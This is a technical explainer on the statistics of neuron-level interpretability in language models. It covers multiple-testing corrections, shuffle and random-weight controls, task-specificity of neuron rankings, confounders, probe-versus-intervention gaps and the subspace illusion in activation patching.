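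Better estimates can remove some of the variation. Wu and colleagues modified integrated gradients to weight each slope by how far the component's value moves during that step. The connections selected from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. But the results still depend heavily on the choice of method. When Méloux and colleagues changed how the search averaged scores and what it used as replacement values, the overlap with a reference set fell as low as 0.09.

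In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the 10% of hidden neurons with the highest attribution scores on each of 1,000 examples per task, then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of these selections. These recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. Chance cannot explain even this small group, because a neuron with a 10% probability of selection on each example would practically never be selected on 500 out of 1,000. So some neurons matter across a task, but most of the top neurons for one prompt are not among them.

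### Correcting for thousands of tests

A researcher may report every unit with a statistically significant effect instead of ranking the units. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 205 of 4,096 units without any effect will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study that deliberately made this error. The researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper gives a similar example from a BERT model with random weights. Several of the model's internal values correlate significantly with the sentiment of film reviews, but not after correction for the number of tests.

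The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 4,096 units, the threshold becomes 0.0012%, which a unit reaches at about 4.2 standard errors above zero. The probability of any false find is then at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false finds among the reported units. It ranks the units from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/4,096, and accepts all units up to that rank. If 100 units pass, about five of them may be false.

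*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make to the field. These methods can rule out sampling noise, but whether a neuron matters depends on the size of its effect. A corrected test checks only whether an effect is exactly zero, and hardly any effect in a trained network is. With 100,000 pairs and the same spread as before, even an effect of 0.003 logits would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

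### Random neurons, shuffled answers and random weights

Comparing the top-ranked neurons with randomly chosen ones shows whether the ranking does better than random selection. Li and Subramani ablated the recurring neurons and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples per task. In most tasks, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of random neurons. Random neurons are a weak comparison, though, because many barely change when patched or ablated. Ablating the recurring neurons may reduce accuracy more simply because they are more active.

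A neuron may rank highly only because patching it makes a large change to the residual stream. Comparing the top neurons with others from the same layer and token, whose patches add vectors of similar length, tests this. For a hidden neuron, that length is |Δz_j| × ‖c_j‖, the change in the neuron's value times the length of its column. If the comparison neurons have equally large effects, the size of the change explains the top neurons' rank. If their effects are smaller, the direction of the change must matter.

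Shuffling the answers tests whether an effect is specific to the counterfactual prompt's answer. The researcher keeps the patched runs but scores each one against the counterfactual answer from another pair. Suppose patching a neuron's value from "31 plus 5" into "12 plus 5" raises the score of 36 by 0.5 relative to 17. If it also raises the score of 27, an answer from another pair, by 0.4 relative to 17, then only 0.1 of the effect is tied to 36. The rest comes from weakening the original answer or favouring other numbers in general. This control needs no new runs if the researcher has stored the scores of all the answers.

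Many shuffles together also provide a test for the sweep as a whole. For each unit, the researcher subtracts its average over all shuffles, then records the largest remaining effect in the real data and in each shuffle. With B shuffles, the general formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose top effect is at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

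The shuffle test accounts for picking the top neuron out of many, because it compares that neuron with the top neuron from each shuffle. The smallest p-value it can give is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

Finally, repeating the analysis on a model with random weights reveals results that come from the architecture or the analysis rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Even random layers pass on information about the words in a sentence, which probes can use.

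Random weights are usually an easier test for patching results to pass. In the experiment by Vig and colleagues, changing the sentence had almost no effect in the randomised model, so no neuron had much to transmit. A stricter test compares how concentrated the effects are in the trained and randomised models. If the top 1% of neurons account for the same share of the total effect in both, training did not produce the concentration. Another test randomises the blocks but keeps the trained embeddings, which shows how much of an effect was already present in the input vectors.

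### A disputed ranking in Gemma 2 2B

One researcher's informal study of Gemma 2 2B, done in about 20 hours, passed several controls but did not settle its main claim. The researcher scored each hidden neuron by multiplying its activation difference between two prompts by the gradient, as in attribution patching. The prompts were "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with "San Francisco" in place of "Dallas". Patching values from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4% and nearly closed the 6.15-logit gap between "Sacramento" and "Austin".

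The study's summary attributes this to a single neuron, number 270 in layer 19. But according to the detailed account, the patch covered several neurons at several tokens, and neuron 270 supplied 70–80% of the predicted effect. The prediction was 35% too high, so the neuron's real share is uncertain. The result also came after nine failed attempts with other approaches, which a correction for the number of neurons would not account for.

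In another experiment, the model either repeated a question about picking locks or began to answer it. Patching the top 100 neurons shifted the logit difference between the first words of these two responses by 11.06. Patching random neurons shifted it by 0.05, and patching at the wrong token shifted it by 0.75. Reversing the sign of the patches shifted it by 23.13 in the opposite direction. The effect therefore depended on which neurons were patched, at which token and in which direction.

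A reader objected that these results are unsurprising because a small set of neurons would have a large effect even if neurons were random, especially after sorting by gradient. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the effects of the model's 239,616 hidden neurons on one pair of prompts are random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 logits. If the effects add up, the top 100 neurons will together shift the answer by about 3.6 logits, while 100 random neurons will typically shift it by about 0.1 in either direction. The top neurons would therefore have a much larger effect than random ones even in a network without any special neurons.

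The researcher replied that the ranking did not use the gradient alone, because many neurons with a high gradient hardly differ in activation between the prompts, and many that differ have little influence on the answer. But the product of the gradient and the difference in activation is an estimate of the patching effect, so large effects among the top neurons show mainly that the estimate works. More interestingly, the researcher added that the top neurons had sharper peaks of activation, averaging 7.95 standard deviations compared with 4.13 for all neurons, which made them easier to interpret.

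Selection could produce this difference too. In the study's data, neurons that changed more between the prompts tended to have sharper peaks (correlation 0.39), and neurons that change a lot tend to rank higher. A fair comparison would use neurons with equally large changes but low gradients. The reader suggested making a specific claim, of the form "neuron X does Y", that would surprise people in the field. Such a claim would also be easy to test on new prompts, for example with other cities and their state capitals.

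### The transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a finding that passes every test for noise can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that was used in early home computers. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). All three games still started after the removal of any one of 1,565 transistors, and none started after the removal of any one of another 1,560. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, which could wrongly suggest that the chip has a transistor specifically for Donkey Kong.

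Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the three games happens to need. The simulation is deterministic, so the effects were real and would recur on every run. But with only three games, a general-purpose part can look specific to one, and the pattern would probably not hold for a fourth.

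The same problem arises in language models, where a neuron that affects addition but not two other tasks may do something that none of the three comparisons isolates. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their experiment if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and narrow prompt pairs serve the same purpose in a language model.

The chip differs from a language model in other ways. Removing a single transistor stopped every game from starting in 44% of cases, while most single neurons in a language model have little effect. The chip either started a game or failed, whereas a patch produces a graded change that a researcher can compare between answers. Removing a transistor is also closer to ablation than to patching. Engineers designed the chip, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against its known workings. Nobody has a similar design for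 a trained language model, so it is harder to notice when an effect that replicates has been misinterpreted.

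## Comparing neuron rankings between tasks

To find out whether the top neurons in a ranking are specific to addition, a researcher has to repeat the sweep on other tasks and compare the rankings. Stolfo and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of arithmetic, first for whole MLP layers and then for the output dimensions of one layer.

### Late MLP layers in GPT-J

In GPT-J, the late MLP layers (the upper half) at the last token account for 40.2% of the total MLP effect when the two results in a pair differ and 4.4% when they are the same. Stolfo and colleagues found similar drops in three other models, where the share fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%. When they wrote the numbers as words, the share in GPT-J was 27.8% for different results and 4.5% for the same result.

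They then measured the same share on two tasks without arithmetic. In number retrieval, the model reads how many of each of two items a person has and repeats one of the numbers. In factual recall, it completes sentences like "Paris is the capital of". The late layers' share was 8.7% for number retrieval and 4.2% for factual recall. Since the answer in number retrieval is also a number, the type of answer alone can't explain the large share in arithmetic.

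However, large effects elsewhere in the model reduce the late layers' share even if the late layers' own effect is unchanged. Retrieval prompts had such effects at the tokens of the item in question, and factual prompts had them in the early layers at the subject. On retrieval prompts, layers 14–20 still had a visible effect at the last token.

Another experiment tested whether the late layers become more important as a model learns a task. Pythia 2.8B correctly answered only 0.9% of questions with three operands. After fine-tuning on them, it correctly answered 39.7%, and the late layers' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. But the share with the result held fixed also rose, from 6.7% to 13.6%. The late layers evidently gained influence, but part of that gain probably concerns the operands rather than the result.

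### Overlap between rankings in layer 19

Two tasks can use the same layer but different dimensions of its output. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in layer 19, which had the largest effect of the late MLP layers on every task. They patched each of its 4,096 output dimensions at the last token and ranked the dimensions by average effect, separately for four kinds of prompt: arithmetic with digits, arithmetic with number words, number retrieval and factual recall. All numbers were between 1 and 20 so that arithmetic and retrieval had the same range of answers. They then counted how many of the top 400 dimensions each pair of rankings shared.

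Even unrelated rankings share some units. If each list is a random selection of 400 out of 4,096, any unit in the first list has a probability of p = 400/4,096, or 9.8%, of also being in the second. The expected number of shared units is therefore 400 × p ≈ 39. The standard deviation is

√[400 × p × (1 − p) × (4,096 − 400) / (4,096 − 1)] ≈ 5.6,

so about 95% of random pairs share between 28 and 50 units, or 7% to 12.5%.

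| Rankings | Overlap | Shared units | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with digits and with words | 50% | 200 | 29 above |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% | 88–92 | about 9 above |
| Arithmetic and factual recall | 9–10% | 36–40 | less than 1 |

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model uses distinct circuits for different kinds of prediction, though these may be in similar layers. The table only partly supports this. Arithmetic with digits shares many more top units with arithmetic in words than with retrieval. But many of the top arithmetic units also rank high on retrieval, which requires no calculation, and this overlap is more than twice what chance would produce.

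The chance level assumes that every unit is equally likely to rank high. Outlier dimensions, whose values vary widely on all kinds of prompts, could rank high on many tasks and create overlap without any shared computation. They probably explain little of the overlap here, because they should also have ranked near the top for both arithmetic and facts.

### Other explanations for the overlap

Overlap counts don't reflect the size of the effects, as Stolfo and colleagues point out. If two tasks depend on the same ten units and the other 390 units in each list are there because of noise, the lists will share about 47 units, or 12%, which chance alone could produce.

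Noise also limits how much two rankings can agree, so the overlap between two sweeps of the same task is the highest that one can expect between different tasks. Stolfo and colleagues don't report this ceiling. If effects are normally distributed and noise accounts for half of their variance, two sweeps of the same task share only about 32% of their top 400 units. One can correct for both chance and noise with

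(overlap − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

The 22% overlap between arithmetic and retrieval is 15% of the possible agreement above chance if the ceiling is 90%, and 55% if the ceiling is 32%.

The 50% overlap between digits and words gives some information about the ceiling. If the researchers sampled the two sets of prompts separately, noise can only have lowered the overlap, so in at least one of the two arithmetic rankings, half or more of the top units should reappear on new prompts. We have no comparable evidence for the other tasks. The factual ranking is the most doubtful, because the late MLP layers contribute so little to factual recall at the last token. If that ranking is mostly noise, it will overlap with any other ranking at the chance level, whether or not the model uses the same neurons for both tasks.

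The rankings for arithmetic and retrieval may agree partly because both tasks have answers between 1 and 20. A neuron that raises the score of "17" could rank high on both without adding or retrieving anything. Factual recall has names as answers, so its low overlap with arithmetic may reflect the difference between names and numbers. A stricter test of specificity would compare arithmetic with other tasks that require a new number, such as finding the next item in a sequence. It would also compare addition with multiplication, which this analysis combines into one ranking.

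Low overlap between two tasks' top output dimensions is weak evidence that the tasks use different neurons. To first order, patching output dimension k has an effect of g_k Δm_k, where g_k depends on which answers the researcher compares. Suppose one hidden neuron with column (2, 2) rises by 1 in both tasks, so Δm is (2, 2) in each. If g is (1, 0) for a pair of numbers and (0, 1) for a pair of countries, the top dimension is 1 for the first task and 2 for the second, even though the same hidden neuron has an effect of 2 on both.

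The sweep covered only one layer at one token, so it is unknown whether arithmetic and factual recall share neurons in the early layers, where both tasks showed large effects.

### Shared fraction and Jaccard index

Stolfo and colleagues divided the number of shared units by the size of one list, while the Jaccard index divides it by the number in either list. If two lists of equal size share a fraction s of their members, their Jaccard index is

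J = s / (2 − s).

The 50% overlap between digits and words corresponds to a Jaccard index of 33%, and the 22% overlap between arithmetic and retrieval corresponds to 12%. The chance level also drops. Two random selections of 40% of all neurons have an expected overlap of 40%, but a Jaccard index of about 25% (0.4/1.6).

The difference matters for *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026), which aims to run language models on small devices by loading only some of the hidden neurons. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 3B on question answering, summarisation and translation, and selected the 40% most active neurons in each layer for each task. They report an overlap of 24–26% between tasks and take this as proof that each task activates its own set of neurons.

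The paper does not define overlap. If 24–26% is a Jaccard index, it is almost exactly what random selections would produce, so the rankings would be unrelated. If it is the fraction of one task's selected neurons that are also selected for the other, it is far below the 40% expected by chance, and the neurons most active on one task would tend to be inactive on the other. Neither reading fits the paper's other comparison, which also used the top 40% for each task and found an overlap of 68–72%. The lower figure may be the number of shared neurons as a percentage of all neurons in the layer. The tasks would then share 60–65% of their selected neurons, which is close to the other result and suggests that they mostly use the same ones.

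Kabakibo and colleagues also compared ten groups of ten prompts within each task and found overlaps between 58.6% and 69.5%. The arithmetic study has no such within-task comparison to show how high the overlap between tasks could be expected to get, though groups of ten prompts give noisier results than a full sample. If the 68–72% overlap between tasks was measured the same way, it is at least as high as the overlap between small samples of a single task, and there is little sign of task-specific neurons.

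The researchers selected neurons by absolute activation, not by their effect on the output. The selected neurons do matter as a group. When the researchers loaded the selected 70% of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and used an existing method to choose among them at run time, the model gave exactly correct answers to 11.6% of questions on one benchmark, compared with 0.26% for a random 70%. But this shows only that the model needs its active neurons. Testing whether they are task-specific would require loading the neurons selected for translation and then asking the model to summarise.

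### Searching for task-specific neurons

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons by examining how gradients vary at a few special tokens in the prompt, such as separators, as *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) explains. Inhibiting or amplifying the neurons they found considerably changed performance on the chosen task and had little effect on unrelated tasks. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) also reported task-specific neurons and used them in a fine-tuning method intended to keep models from forgetting earlier tasks. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examined the conditions under which a domain acquires dedicated neurons. According to its subtitle, the deciding factor is the granularity of the training data.

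Some methods select neurons in a way that makes them look specific. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* describes one that gives less weight to neurons that appear for many different queries and removes those associated with generic tokens, such as the letters of answer options. A low overlap between queries is then partly a result of this filtering. Testing whether the remaining neurons affect only their own task requires an intervention.

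In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) turned four tasks (recognising names, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning) into multiple-choice questions. For each task, they used integrated gradients on five example questions, each with three different orders of the answer options, to find 100 hidden neurons that supported the correct choice and 100 that worked against it. They then changed 100 of these neurons in total, silencing supportive ones and doubling the values of opposing ones. In LLaMA 2 7B, this reduced accuracy on 100 other questions per task by a relative 51.4% on average. Changing the 100 most active neurons instead had almost no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction, so a neuron's activity was a poor guide to its influence here.

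Some neurons appeared in the sets for all four tasks, and changing them affected all four. After Li and colleagues excluded these, silencing or amplifying a task's remaining neurons to impair performance mainly affected that task. Intervening to improve performance sometimes helped other tasks too. The same neuron could also support one task and hinder another. Counting the overlap between lists of supportive neurons would show only that the neuron was on one list and not the other.

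Every question had four lettered options, so the common neurons may have more to do with choosing a letter than with any ability the tasks share. The researchers also tried different mixes of supportive and opposing neurons and reported the best result for each method, which probably overstates the effects somewhat. Silencing or doubling a neuron tests whether it influences the output, but doesn't test whether it carries the difference between two inputs.

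### Forty-six tasks in six large models

The broadest comparison so far is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026), which tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20, including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The researchers chose these four domains because different networks in the human brain support them, although brain studies have not tested many of the individual tasks.

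Each task consists of prompt pairs, usually several hundred to 1,000 or more, and the two prompts in a pair have different answers. For example, one pair replaces 132 − 129 with 130 − 129, and another asks how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. Han and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, and only tasks in which it did so for at least 60% of pairs. They used attribution patching to score every hidden neuron at the last token of the prompt, summed the scores over all pairs, and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

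The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains. The researchers shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, and none of the shuffles produced a difference this large. Each of the six models showed the same pattern, and an algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

Both averages are far above what random selection would give. In the smallest model, Mistral Small 24B, two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 260 of their 1,311 neurons and two tasks from different domains shared about 80, while two random sets would share one or two. Han and colleagues describe the neurons of different domains as largely distinct. Most of them are, but tasks as different as arithmetic and social reasoning still share many top neurons. Some of these may be neurons whose values change a lot on any prompt.

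The contrast between domains also depends on how many neurons one selects. The last column below is the expected Jaccard index of two random sets.

| Neurons selected | Same domain | Different domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The ratio between the first two columns falls from 5.4 to 1.4 as the selection grows. The most specific neurons are therefore near the top of the rankings, and a list as broad as the top 10% in GPT-J's layer 19 could hide much of the difference between tasks. As in the arithmetic study, we would need to know how much the rankings from two halves of the same task's prompts overlap to tell whether 12.9% is a small part of the possible overlap or most of it.

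### Patching one task's neurons during another task

Han and colleagues also tested whether the neurons selected for one task affect another. They ran the second task's original prompt and gave the first task's top neurons the values they have on the second task's counterfactual prompt. For instance, they could select neurons using addition, then patch them while the model worked out the output of a short program. This avoids a weakness of counting overlap, which gives neurons with small effects as much weight as neurons with large ones.

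Patching neurons that were influential on one task lowered accuracy on another task by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were from different domains. Neurons from formal reasoning tasks lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal reasoning tasks and 3.0 points on tasks outside the domain. The corresponding drops were 20.4 and less than 0.5 points for language, 16.0 and 4.1 for physical reasoning, and 7.9 and 2.0 for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant. These cross-domain results are a better control than patching random neurons because the patched neurons are known to influence at least one task.

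Replacing the neurons' activations with their means lowered scores much less than patching did. In Qwen2.5 32B, patching neurons from other formal tasks lowered the formal reasoning score by 32.9 points, while mean ablation lowered it by only 8.0. On physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. Han and colleagues explain that a counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while a mean only removes information. The top neurons can evidently change the model's answers, but the model can get most answers right without the information these neurons carry.

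To check that the pattern didn't come from the prompts, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but hardly any of the others. The domains were less distinct in this model, and nearly all of the remaining difference came from language. This suggests that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 small has only 36,864 hidden neurons, so the top 0.1% is 37 neurons per task, too few for a precise measure of overlap. It also differs from the large models in many ways besides ability.

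Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so Han and colleagues also compared the neuron overlap between tasks with the similarity between their prompts, measured in four ways. None of the four measures recovered the domains as well as neuron overlap did. When they controlled for prompt similarity, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, although the difference was smallest with the measure based on the meaning of whole sentences.

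Similar templates are harder to rule out as a cause of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, with two solved examples before the question. Three of the social tasks also have two solved examples, so the existing data would allow a direct test. If these three share more neurons with the seven physical tasks than the other social tasks do, some of the overlap comes from the format.

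In three of the four logic tasks, the counterfactual prompt keeps the same premises but changes the question from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". A neuron that carries the conclusion drawn from the premises has the same value on both prompts, so this comparison can't find it. The selected neurons are more likely to respond to the wording of the question or affect which of the two answers the model gives. If different logic tasks share such neurons, that is only weak evidence that they share the neurons that do the reasoning.

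The study gives good evidence that groups of hidden neurons can be specific to a broad domain. Its evidence for neurons specific to a single task is much weaker, because the neurons selected for one formal task also strongly affected the other formal tasks. The study also doesn't identify any single neuron as specific, since the researchers always patched at least several hundred at once.

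## Telling a real effect from evidence of encoding

A neuron can strongly affect addition without encoding anything about the sum, even if the effect recurs on new prompts and is much larger than that of random neurons. A neuron encodes a property of the task, such as the carry, if its value tracks that property and later layers use the value as a sign of it. Several mechanisms other than encoding can produce effects just as large and repeatable.

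### Neurons that disable the whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable a language model. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed on average. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

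In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to raise perplexity sharply. Zeroing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, far worse than picking tokens at random. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised it from 10 to about 22,000. Searches using different kinds of text and five languages found the same neurons, and zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons did far less damage. The finding therefore passes the usual checks for ruling out noise.

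A real effect would still be easy to misread in an experiment on a single task. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, "Paris" had a probability of 74% with one critical neuron set to zero, 46% with two, and 0.0005% with all three. Zeroing the critical neurons in three models of about this size also reduced their scores to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions. One benchmark has four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers of any kind. Someone who tested only questions about capitals would miss this and might conclude that the neurons store geographical knowledge.

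Most of the critical neurons were in the output of W_out, so they appear to be output dimensions. The ranking also favours units with very large values, because it uses the raw size of each change. If the critical neurons are outlier dimensions, normalisation could explain the collapse. Suppose a vector has four coordinates of 100 and 96 coordinates of 1, and the model rescales it to a standard length. Zeroing three of the large coordinates halves the vector's length, so rescaling makes the small coordinates twice as large as they would be with nothing zeroed. Zeroing the fourth as well makes them 20 times as large.

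Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar threshold. Zeroing any three of its four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, while zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit. They argue against outliers because the results hardly change between 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit precision. This rules out rounding errors, but the neurons could still have unusually large values. A better test would zero the neurons while keeping the normalisation rescaling factor at its original value. If the model then works normally, the damage came through normalisation.

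Patching between similar prompts is less prone to this problem, since a coordinate that is huge on both prompts may hardly change. Measuring the effect on unrelated tasks is still worthwhile. If patching raises a neuron's value by 1.7 on an addition prompt, the researcher can raise it by the same amount on geography questions or ordinary news text and check whether the change does as much harm.

### Effects credited to the wrong property

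Suppose a model writes something toxic in response to 20 of 100 prompts about politics and 2 of 100 prompts about cooking. A neuron has the value 1 on every political prompt and 0 on every cooking prompt. Its average is 0.91 when the output is toxic and 0.45 when it is not, so it looks like a toxicity neuron. Within either topic, however, its value is the same for toxic and nontoxic outputs. Statisticians call the topic a confounder.

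Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, examined this problem in Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. The models completed prompts from a dataset on toxic language, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers used an algorithm to cluster the prompts into three topics. For each MLP layer, they estimated how much of the prompt's effect on toxicity passed through that layer, once ignoring topic and once using weights that make prompt and topic statistically independent. The layers' contributions were more even after the adjustment, especially in Bloomz, which suggests that the unadjusted estimates had overstated how localised toxicity was.

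The experiment is preliminary, as Fotouhi and colleagues say. It estimates the effects of whole MLP layers, not single neurons, and does so from recorded activations without patching anything. In Phi-3-mini, the three topics had similar toxicity rates (4.8%, 5.0% and 5.9%). Topic is also not quite a confounder in the usual sense, because it can influence a language model only through the prompt. It can still distort the estimate because the analysis represents each prompt by a compressed summary, which may leave out some information about the topic.

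In a patching experiment, the researcher sets the neuron's value directly, so a confounder cannot create a false effect, but it can still lead the researcher to misdescribe a real one. If the toxic prompts are about politics and the harmless ones about cooking, patching may find neurons that encode the topic rather than toxicity. Similarly, sums with a carry tend to be larger than sums without one, so a neuron that tracks the size of the result may look like a carry neuron.

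Prompts that separate the two properties can answer the question. "14 plus 18" and "11 plus 21" both give 32, but only the first requires a carry. Suppose we patch a neuron's value from the second prompt into the first. If the neuron signals the carry, the model should move towards 22, the answer without the carried ten. If it holds the first operand, the model should move towards 11 + 18 = 29, and if it holds the second, towards 14 + 21 = 35. If it holds only the sum, nothing should change. The researcher therefore has to record the model's scores for 22, 29 and 35, though none of them is the answer to either prompt.

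### Information that the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that probes rank highest are the ones the model uses. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of each word's residual-stream vector at layers 2, 7 and 12, not hidden neurons in the MLP layers.

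They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a probe that assumes normally distributed values and adds the most informative neuron at each step. The third ranked neurons without a probe, by how much their averages differed between, say, past-tense and present-tense words. Researchers usually judge such a ranking by training a probe on the top neurons alone and measuring its accuracy. But in roughly half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one kind of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other kind did with its own best neurons. Accuracy therefore reflected the choice of probe more than the quality of the neurons.

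To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons and let the remaining layers run. Let q(z) be the average vector of words with the original attribute value and q(z′) the average for the value they wanted instead. They shifted each chosen neuron k from h_k to

h_k + α_k (q_k(z′) − q_k(z)),

where α_k fell from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. They counted a success when the model kept the word but changed the attribute, for instance from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting 50 neurons succeeded in 37% of cases. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never succeeded and caused errors in only 1% of cases.

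The ranking that assumed normal distributions did best for small sets of neurons when judged by probes, but it usually did worst in the interventions. For grammatical number in Spanish at layer 12, its success rate levelled off at 16% with 140 neurons, while the ranking by averages reached 40% with 80. The neurons from which a probe can most easily read an attribute are evidently not always the ones that can be used to change the model's answer.

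The comparison favors the ranking by averages, though. That ranking selects the neurons with the largest difference between q(z) and q(z′), and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the same difference, so its neurons receive larger shifts. A shift of eight times the average difference is also far more than changing a word's tense would normally cause, and smaller shifts had less success. The results are good evidence that the rankings differ in influence, but weaker evidence about how the model uses these neurons on ordinary text.

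Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, followed probing with patching, which should in principle close this gap. They wanted to know which neurons in BERT distinguish text written by people from text written by language models. BERT had no training on this task, so they joined its vectors for a special token at the start of each text, one from each of the 12 layers, into a single vector of 9,216 numbers and trained a linear probe on it. The probe was right 90.5% to 98.8% of the time, depending on which of six models had written the machine text. A second probe, trained to use as few of these numbers as possible, selected between 53 and 92.

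Blicharz and Grunwald then replaced these coordinates in human-written texts with their values from machine-written texts on similar subjects. This changed the probe's prediction from human to machine in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as replacing the same number of random coordinates did. They conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's predictions.

But the patched numbers went straight to the first probe and never back into BERT. A patch at layer 3 did not affect layer 4, and BERT produced no output that could have changed. If the probe's score is w · z, patching a set S of coordinates changes it by

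Σ w_i (z_i′ − z_i), summed over the coordinates i in S.

The result therefore depends only on the probe's weights and on how the stored values differ between texts. Both probes learned from the same texts and labels, so we should expect coordinates useful to one to influence the other. The experiment explains something about the detector the researchers built, but cannot show that BERT itself uses the distinction. Replacing the selected coordinates with their averages lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six models, so even the probe's accuracy depended little on them in those models.

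For patching to show that a model uses a neuron, the change must pass through the model's later layers to an answer the model itself gives. With BERT, one could patch the neurons during a run and measure how its predictions for missing words change, but predicting missing words is a different task from detecting machine-written text.

### The subspace illusion

Even a patch that passes through the whole model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers often patch along a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons, instead of patching one neuron. If v is a vector of length 1, and h and h′ are a layer's hidden neurons on the original and counterfactual prompts, the patched vector is

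h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

An algorithm can search for the v whose patch best produces the counterfactual answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a search can succeed in a layer that contributes nothing to the task.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

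0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3 = x.

The input affects the output only through neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never changes. For an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, h is (1, 0, 1) and h′ is (5, 0, 5). Patching either neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect.

Combining the two gives the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). Then v · h is 0.71 and v · h′ is 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly without changing neuron 3. The difference between v · h and v · h′ comes from neuron 1, but the patch changes the output by switching on neuron 2.

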